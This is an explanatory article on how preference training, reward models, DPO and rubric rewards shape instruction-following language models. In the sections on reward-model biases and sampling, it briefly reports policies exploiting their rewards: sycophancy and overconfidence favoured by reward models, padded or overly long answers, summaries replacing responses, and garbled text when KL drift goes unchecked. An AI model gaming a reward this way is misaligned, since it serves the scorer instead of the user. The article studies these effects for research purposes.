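# How preferences between whole responses train language models to follow instructions, and what the models come to represent

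## How preference training for instruction-following works

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers combine it with other kinds of training to turn a model that continues text into one that does what a user asks. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the judgments to train a second model to score responses. The language model then generates responses, the second model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

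Each score covers a complete response, but a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. This raises the question of how a single score for a whole response changes the probabilities of individual tokens. A second question is whether a model that follows instructions internally represents the instruction, or how good its answer is, and if so, whether the training created that representation.

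Preference training relies on judgments about which response is better, so it doesn't need a written rule for judging responses. For example, a model might answer the prompt "Name three fruits in alphabetical order, with no commentary" with either "Apple, banana, cherry." or "Apple, banana, cherry. All three go well in a smoothie." Both responses list three fruits in the right order, but the second adds commentary. Almost anyone could pick the better response in a couple of seconds, but it is far harder to write a rule that picks correctly here and for every other prompt a user might type.

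### From continuing text to answering

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. This objective does not require the model to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

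The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers to instructions. The objective is still next-token prediction, though training normally counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model is not trained to predict users' questions. SFT gives the model the basic habit of answering, but it is an imprecise way to improve the quality of the answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. SFT also does not show the model bad responses marked as bad, so the smoothie remark would just be missing from the examples.

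Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and adds a comparison that SFT lacks. Each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, and the preference applies to each response as a whole.

### Once around the loop

The loop starts with the SFT model writing several responses to a prompt. People, or another language model standing in for them, then say which they prefer. For the fruit prompt, they choose the bare list.

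Those choices train a reward model, which is often a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one, using a formula that converts the gap between the two scores into a probability of preference. The resulting response-level reward scores the complete response but doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered the score. For example, the bare list might get 1.5 and the smoothie answer −0.5, but the −0.5 doesn't show that the smoothie lowered the score.

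This stage can run without human raters. The language model receives a batch of prompts without example answers and samples responses to them. Each sampled response, stored with the probability of each of its tokens, is called a rollout. The reward model scores every rollout, and the training algorithm then raises the probabilities of tokens in responses that scored higher than expected and lowers them in responses that scored lower. Clipping limits the size of each step so that a single batch doesn't change the model too much.

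A KL term also penalizes the model for giving tokens different probabilities from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's responses and fitting a new reward model to them.

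### States, actions and advantages

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for this process. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Once the response has reached "Apple, banana," the state is the fruit prompt followed by those words. If the action is "cherry", the next state is the same text with "cherry" added. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, with no outside influence such as an opponent's move.

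The reward is the score, and the advantage is an estimate of how much better a token or response did than expected. The update depends more directly on the advantage than on the raw score. If the policy's answers to the fruit prompt usually earn about 1.0, the bare list, at 1.5, has an advantage of +0.5, and the smoothie answer, at −0.5, has an advantage of −1.5. The update makes tokens more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, with a stronger push when the advantage is further from zero. A response with a fairly high score can therefore become less likely if the policy usually does better on that prompt.

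Researchers differ on what counts as an action. Some treat the whole response as a single action that earns a single reward. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout. Others take the token-level view, which treats the response as a sequence of token choices, each with its own state (formally, a Markov decision process). *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) sets out the token-level version and argues for giving tokens their own rewards. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for the single action because, in practice, the reward model's score goes to the token that ends the response and every other token carries only its share of the KL penalty, so modeling half-finished responses helps little. The drawback of the bandit view, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, is sparse feedback, since a response gets only one number whether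 it has five tokens or five hundred.

This choice affects how the code computes advantages. Lambert explains that bandit-style implementations compute one advantage for the response and copy it to every token. Token-level implementations typically add a value model, which predicts the reward from a partly written response, so the advantage can vary from token to token. With a copied advantage, the "Apple" in the smoothie answer gets the same downward push as "smoothie", even though "Apple" was a good way to begin. The bare list pushes "Apple" back up, so some of this error cancels over many samples. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens were responsible for the reward.

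### From Atari clips to InstructGPT

In early work on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

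When Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, training models to summarize Reddit posts, they gave one reward to each entire summary. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. This was partly because the models learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the feedback-trained models by about 5%.

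Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended preference training from summaries to instructions of nearly every kind. They hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model. They first used demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They described the setup as a bandit environment, with one reward per response, but also added a KL penalty at each token, so they treated a response both as a whole and as a sequence of tokens.

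They called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. The 85% overstates the effect of preference training, because plain GPT-3 had no instruction training of any kind. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, which comes closer to measuring what the comparisons added to imitation. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, like the kind in the fruit prompt or a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did.

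InstructGPT's three steps became the template for ChatGPT, but preference training is now one of several components. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, with reinforcement learning taking a growing share of the computation. Several developers have recently trained separate specialist models and then merged their skills into one model.

### Two close relatives

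Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model or rollouts, so training never scores the model's new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple classification loss can optimize for the same goal, high reward with little drift from the reference model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In one comparison in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one. DPO's average scores were slightly higher, though the team had not tuned PPO much.

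Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still uses rollouts but replaces preferences with a program that checks each response. A response that passes gets a fixed reward, which was 10 in Tülu 3, and one that fails gets 0. Lambert and colleagues used RLVR for mathematics and for instructions whose constraints a program can test. The fruit prompt can only partly be checked this way. A script can confirm that a response consists of three words in alphabetical order, but it would also pass "Anvil, bucket, chair," which names no fruit. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3's score from 81.1 to 82.4, a modest gain over a model that had already been through SFT and DPO.

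The Tülu 3 models went through all three kinds of training in turn, and such mixtures are common. This matters for studying how preference-based reinforcement learning changes a model internally. A finding about a model trained with DPO, or with RLVR on mathematics, may also hold for one trained on a reward model's scores, but researchers need to show that it does.

### Tools for looking inside

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. When a pattern in the activations reliably tracks a property of the text or the task, such as whether the prompt forbids commentary, researchers say that the model has a representation of that property. The strength of this claim depends on how they found the pattern.

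A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. To build one for the fruit example, a researcher would run the model on many prompts, half of them forbidding commentary, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two halves apart. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about whether commentary was forbidden. Steering is one way to test whether the model uses that information. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model writes and checks whether its behavior changes. If adding the "no commentary" direction to an ordinary prompt removes the smoothie remarks and leaves the rest of the answer intact, the direction probably plays some part in whether the model makes such remarks.

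Probes need labels, so they can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) contrasts them with sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. However, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) warns that the features may be artifacts of a particular training run, in which case steering with them can fail unpredictably.

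Researchers can't tell where a representation came from by studying only the finished model, even if they find a reliable feature or probe. To attribute the representation to preference training, they have to make the same measurement on the model from before that training began.

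## Turning comparisons of answers into a single score

In RLHF, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model's scores. What those scores capture depends on how developers build and train the reward model.

### A language model with one output

The reward model's new output layer is usually a small linear layer that converts the activations at one position into a single number, or scalar. Lambert explains that this position is usually the last token of the response, often a special end-of-sequence marker. The model processes text from left to right, so only the activations at the last token can reflect the whole prompt and response.

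The score depends on the prompt as well as the response. "Apple, banana, cherry." should get a high score as an answer to the fruit prompt and a low one as an answer to a request for a poem.

### From a choice to a loss

The formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a positive strength *p* and puts the chance that a judge picks item *i* over item *j* at *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). An item twice as strong as its rival therefore wins two times in three. Reward models write each strength as e^*r*, which lets the score *r* take any value, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

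P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives the bare list of fruits a score of 1.2 and the smoothie answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the choice the annotators made. The loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

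loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = −log 0.69 = 0.37

If the annotators had picked the smoothie answer, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs. The push to widen each pair's gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.31. Once the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, the gap is 2, the loss is 0.13 and the push falls to 0.12. Pairs the model already ranks confidently and correctly therefore have little influence on training.

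The formula also allows for disagreement among annotators. If they split 69 to 31 on a certain kind of pair, a gap of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people prefer one response, not necessarily how much better it is. A small flaw that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a serious error that half the annotators miss.

When annotators rank several responses, developers split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and Lambert notes that scattering them through the dataset makes the reward model overfit. To avoid this, Ouyang and colleagues kept them together and averaged their losses. Some annotators also rate each response, for example from 1 to 5. Most developers reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team trained the reward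 model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was clearer, but Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

### Why the scores need a zero point

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.2 and 10.4, but the gap, the probability and the loss stay the same. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because training never compares responses to different prompts. So a score of 1.2 on the fruit prompt and 3.0 on a request for a poem doesn't mean the poem was the better answer.

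This matters in the next stage because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. If every score were 10 points higher, almost any response would look better than expected until the estimate of the expected reward adjusted. Developers therefore normalize the scores first. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't remove differences between prompts, so some algorithms compute advantages by comparing each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

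### What one number leaves out

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It carries less when the choice is predictable. If one response has a 69% chance of winning, the choice carries about 0.89 bits on average. That choice combines judgments about compliance with the instruction, correctness, tone and length. When an annotator rejects the smoothie answer, the data don't show whether the problem was the forbidden commentary, the chatty tone or the extra words. A reward model can separate these causes only over many comparisons, and only if they vary independently. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, the model can learn to reward length itself.

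The output again combines qualities such as accuracy and format into one score. A response that makes a false claim in the requested format and a correct response in the wrong format can both score 0.4, so the policy gets the same feedback for both.

Reward models are poor at ranking responses by compliance alone. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions with about five constraints each. For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses, which limited differences in style. People checked every constraint unless a script existed to do so. One response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. The researchers measured how well judges, including reward models, reproduced these preferences, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. None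 of the eight dedicated reward models scored above 0.133, while human checkers working from a list of the constraints reached 0.755.

The reward model that scored 0.133, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, also led RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. So a model can be good at predicting which response is better overall and still miss most differences in whether responses did what the prompt asked.

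### Biases in the score

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models favor answers for reasons that have little to do with quality. Four were near the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used mathematics or knowledge questions with known answers, so the researchers could see when a bias led a model to score a wrong answer above a right one.

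One test for length bias used grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at choosing between the wrong answer and the short correct one, but it usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

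In the overconfidence test, some answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models favored the one stated without doubt. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it was right.

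To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The rates for two models of the same size were 24% and 58%, so the choice of reward model matters a great deal.

Answer order also affected the scores, with deviations of 2 to 28% when the correct option moved among positions A to D. To measure bias toward particular models' styles, the researchers calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models.

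Some of these biases were easy to reduce. The researchers averaged the reward model's final activations for responses with a feature, such as padding, and for responses without it. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, which they removed from the activations before the last layer computed the score. This linear correction reduced the length and overconfidence biases, and it reduced the order bias in three of the five models. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

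Linear correction didn't work for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. This makes sense if the reward model treats agreement as evidence of correctness, which it often is when users know the subject. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' styles as resistant to linear correction. They did not train policies on the biased scores, so their results don't show how much of each bias a policy would pick up.

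### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can also get preferences from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

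This comparison alone can't rule out differences in the preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training and, with about 77,000 comparisons, narrowed only during the first third. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, which still didn't close the gap between either model and one built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the effect on full responses could be smaller. Still, the results suggest that where preference data provide little information about a question, a reward model's scores reflect what its base model learned in pretraining.

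### Scoring against a list of criteria

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers turned to rubric rewards, also called checklist rewards. A rubric replaces the question "Which response is better?" with narrower questions written for one prompt. For the fruit prompt, these could be "Does the response name three fruits?", "Are they in alphabetical order?" and "Does the response avoid commentary?" A judge, usually a large language model, answers each question, and a formula combines the answers into a single reward for the whole response.

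Either people or models can write the criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) uses human-written rubrics. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, had a model search for relevant facts and common mistakes before writing criteria, so that the list would cover more than clarity and coherence. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two simpler methods. In one, a language model writes the checklist from the instruction alone. In the other, the model is first given several responses of varying quality, then lists the ways they could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item. The second method produced better checklists overall, and training with them produced a better model on most measures.

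In the same study, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave each response 25 scores from 0 to 100 on each item, and the researchers averaged them. For items that code could check exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, they averaged the judge's score with the result of a small program. The response's final score was a weighted average over all the items. Grading pairs of responses to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Other teams use methods that take less computation. Mei and colleagues take a simple average of yes-or-no verdicts, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score.

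A rubric reward is only as reliable as its judge. In Wen and colleagues' tests, judges given a list of constraints usually ranked responses better than judges that compared whole responses without one. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a correlation of 0.609 with the human-checked preferences, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.525, compared with 0.755 for people. Judges did better on constraints about numbers and format than on those about style or social situation, and they had the most trouble detecting violations. Stronger models have since been released, but the task also gets harder as models improve, because judges did worse on responses from stronger models.

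Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the checklist study, reached only 0.181 with a list of constraints and 0.048 without one. The repeated scoring and the checking programs may have made up for some of this weakness. The checklist study therefore tests what checklists can do with a fairly poor judge.

### Checklists against reward models

The checklist study is one of the most direct comparisons of rubrics and reward models for instruction-following. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampled two responses to each prompt, and used different methods to choose the preferred response. They then trained a separate model on each method's choices. All the training used direct preference optimization (DPO), so the results concern the quality of the preferences and don't show what happens when reinforcement learning optimizes a policy against a rubric.

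| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

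The first three benchmarks test explicit constraints, and the last two test general helpfulness. Checklists did best on all three constraint benchmarks, while both reward models made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. The 1.3-point gain on IFEval is small, and the researchers warn that slight differences on that benchmark are probably noise. The 3.9-point gain on FollowBench is more convincing. It was largest for constraints on content, where the checklist raised the score from 60.0 to 66.4 and the Skywork model lowered it to 52.8. The row without a checklist shows that the large judge did not produce the gains by itself.

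The paper's title is broader than these results support. The Skywork reward model beat checklists on both general benchmarks, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. It also predicted people's preferences better on the original RewardBench. The results fit the view that a reward model learns what people like in an answer overall, while a checklist keeps the scoring focused on what the prompt required.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later improved on the checklist results with Rubric-ARM, which trains both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it. With the same starting policy and DPO, training on its preferences gave scores of 80.4 on IFEval and 83.7 on InFoBench. A version that repeated the DPO stage scored 80.8 and 85.0.

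There is less evidence from training in which a rubric scores the policy's new responses as it learns. *QUBRIC* (2026) used reinforcement learning with rubrics and rewrote the prompts to suit them. Its policy rose from 71.0 to 76.5 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts but lost 1.7 points on IFEval. When the policy was trained with a Skywork reward model instead, its responses grew so long that they exceeded the benchmarks' limits, despite a length penalty. This is evidence against that reward model in that setup, but there are no benchmark scores to compare.

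Training with rubrics also has side effects. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on Rubric-ARM's reward raised the count of added closings on IFEval from 10 to 133. Rewards from the paper's own method, ReVeR, raised it only to 15 or 23. The checklist researchers found in early experiments that some models wrote an overview of the response instead of the response, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes rubric training that still needed a separate length penalty, which subtracted up to half a point of reward as a response approached 8,192 tokens.

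### What averaging loses

Judging a response on separate criteria keeps information that a reward model's single score discards. A developer can see which requirement the response failed, give important requirements more weight, and check requirements with a program where possible. Much of this information is lost when a formula combines the verdicts into one reward.

With three equally weighted criteria for the fruit prompt, the smoothie answer scores two out of three, losing a point for its commentary. "Banana, apple, cherry." also scores two because the order is wrong, and "Anvil, bucket, chair" scores two because it names no fruit. All three responses get the same reward, though few people would find them equally bad. Because of this ambiguity, Wen and colleagues didn't use averages to decide which response was better.

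One alternative is to reward a response only if it meets every criterion. This stops minor successes from making up for a serious failure, but it gives no credit for partial progress. A policy that meets each of seven criteria 90% of the time, with independent failures, would meet all seven only 48% of the time. A high average can therefore hide a much lower rate of fully compliant answers. Benchmarks often report both measures, as *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) does for IFEval and AdvancedIF.

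Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combined minimum requirements with a weighted sum for models that process both images and text. They labeled each criterion as essential or additional. A response gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum. If naming three fruits were essential and the other two criteria were additional, the anvil answer would get zero, while the smoothie answer would keep its partial credit.

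Ties are a further problem, because some algorithms, such as GRPO, learn only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a model based on Qwen3-8B that both answered prompts and wrote the rubrics. They tested it at five points during training. For 27% to 44% of the prompts, every response got the same reward, so those prompts gave the model nothing to learn from. The share was highest at the last checkpoint.

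*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria entirely misses some true measure of quality. The proof applies equally to rubrics, though the survey uses it to argue against single scores. A quality that nobody wrote into the rubric has no effect on the reward, whereas a reward model trained on people's choices can pick up qualities that annotators cared about but never named.

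## Sampling and scoring the model's own answers

A reward model or rubric can change the policy only by scoring responses that the policy has generated. Every training iteration therefore starts by sampling responses from the policy, and those responses limit what it can learn.

### One iteration, step by step

According to Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, the training program draws a batch of prompts, typically 256 to 1,024, and the policy writes one or more responses to each. It picks each token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 favors tokens that were already likely. If the policy has written "Apple, banana," and gives "cherry" a probability of 80% and "date" 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 88% and 12%. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which trains a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model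 on mathematics, uses a temperature of 0.95 and samples 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 responses per iteration.

The program stores the logarithm of each sampled token's probability, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities and soon becomes tiny. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit number, while its natural logarithm is about −347.

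The reward model or judge then scores the finished response. The reference model computes the probability it would have given each token in that response. It can do this in one pass because the text is already written.

During the updates, the tokens, the score and the stored log-probabilities stay fixed. At every step, the program recomputes the current policy's log-probabilities and, if there is a value model, its predictions. Because sampling takes a lot of computation, developers often reuse a batch. Lambert lists two to six passes as typical and warns that beyond about six, the policy has moved too far from the version that generated the responses. After the last pass, the program discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

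PPO takes a lot of memory because it usually needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model at once. At 7 billion parameters each, their weights alone take up about 56 GB.

### A penalty on every token

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model at each token:

penalty = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty and is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. For example, if the policy gives "cherry" a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3, and β is 0.05, then the penalty is 0.05 × log(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 0.05 × 0.69 ≈ 0.035.

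PPO normally subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token and adds the response's score at the last one. The penalty is therefore dense, meaning it gives feedback throughout the response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization training with open models and published the rewards for one summary, in which the reward model's score of 4.50 appears only at the end token.

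The dense part of the signal shows which tokens have become more probable than they were under the reference model, but not whether the change was an improvement. If the probabilities in the example were swapped, "cherry" would receive a bonus of 0.035. Over many sampled responses, though, the average penalty can't fall below zero. GRPO usually puts the penalty directly in the loss instead of the reward, so that it doesn't affect the comparison of scores within a group.

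A KL penalty doesn't prevent drift if the reward model's score rises by more than the penalty. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the total log-ratio per response reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the penalties were roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, but the reward after the penalty was still higher than in other runs. The policy had started running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, as a judge, preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

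### Small details that change the signal

A reward model of this kind outputs a number at every token, but its training only uses the number at the end token. Huang and colleagues show one response for which the outputs were −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Only the 0.65 is a valid score. Code that reads the output one position too early will run without errors but train the policy on a meaningless number. Programs also pad the responses in a batch with filler tokens to make them equally long, and Lambert describes a similar bug in which code attaches the score to the last padding token instead of the last token the policy wrote.

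A response that reaches the length limit has no end token, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave these responses a fixed reward of −1, which encouraged the policy to finish within the limit of 53 tokens. This incentive is weaker when finished responses score lower. For one Reddit post, the SFT model's finished summary scored −3.4, so an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward.

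They also warn against using the same token for padding and for the end of a response. SFT normally ignores padding, so it would ignore the end token too, and the model might never learn to stop. Many of its rollouts would then score −1 regardless of their content.

Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, so the policy would appear to have changed before its first update.

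### What the policy never tries

Training can directly reinforce only the responses the policy writes. Suppose every sampled answer to the fruit prompt ends with a friendly remark. The reward model might score a bare list higher, but there is none to score. If the policy writes a bare list 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of including at least one. If it writes one once in 100,000 responses, even a group of 4,096 has only about a 4% chance. Training on the other responses may still make a bare list more likely, because all the policy's behaviors share the same weights.

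Responses to the same prompt also need to differ in score for GRPO to learn from them. If they all tie, only the KL penalty, if used, still acts on the policy. Ties are common with pass-or-fail rewards. If each of eight responses independently has a 90% chance of passing, all eight get the same reward 43% of the time. With a 50% chance, this happens less than 1% of the time. The signal is therefore weakest on prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails.

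A reward model can output almost any number, so it produces exact ties less often than a rubric of a few yes-or-no criteria. PPO compares each response's reward with the value model's prediction, so it doesn't depend on differences within a group.

### Keeping scores varied

Responses in a group can get equal scores because they are nearly the same or because the rubric misses the differences between them. To tell these cases apart, Chen and colleagues' program checks how much the responses overlap in wording and meaning whenever their scores are equal or nearly so. It skips groups of near-identical responses. If the responses vary, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and later trains the rubric writer to produce criteria that separate them.

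The resulting model beat the strongest method with a fixed training schedule on all eight tasks tested. One weakness is that the method uses the old rubric to decide which of two saved responses counts as better. When both get the same score, a fixed rule picks one, so the rubric writer may learn to favor the worse response.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, get more information from the same verdicts by treating criteria like exam questions. A small network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains a response's pattern of passes and failures, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards. In one test, this separated 83% of tied pairs on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts.

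Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with their method than with GRPO using ordinary rubric points, though they trained each version only once. The method assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality. This assumption is doubtful for the fruit prompt, because naming real fruit and leaving out commentary are quite different skills.

In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) dropped prompts with fewer than four criteria because these tend to produce equal scores. They also gave partial credit and a bonus that grew with the size of the rubric. Accuracy on heart-related questions rose from 0.362 for the base model to 0.502 after SFT and GRPO. GRPO with more standard rubric rewards, a better comparison than the base model, reached 0.396 and 0.412.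 The researchers credit the bonus for part of the gain, but this explanation is uncertain because GRPO's normalization cancels any equal shift or scaling of the scores in a group.

Rubrics can also help when a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal because every answer in a group scores the same. *ARBOR* (2026) trains search agents, which look up information over several steps. It adds rubric scores for the search process to a reward for the final answer. The rubric scores produced differences in reward in 32% to 42% of such groups. They helped most when every answer was wrong, because some searches were still more promising than others.

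### Helping the policy find better responses

If good responses are too rare to appear by chance, developers can give the policy hints. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) adds rubric criteria to the prompt during sampling. Responses in the same group get different numbers of criteria, and the hints fade out as training continues. The policy may become dependent on the hints.

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints more selectively. It finds important criteria that the policy's ordinary responses often miss, adds them to the prompt as hints and samples again. It keeps only the new responses that score above the ordinary responses' average on the complete rubric. The policy then learns to produce these responses from the original prompt, with extra weight on tokens that are unlikely without the hints. This step uses a separate loss, so the hinted responses don't raise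 the average against which GRPO measures the ordinary ones. Once the hints stop helping much, training continues without them.

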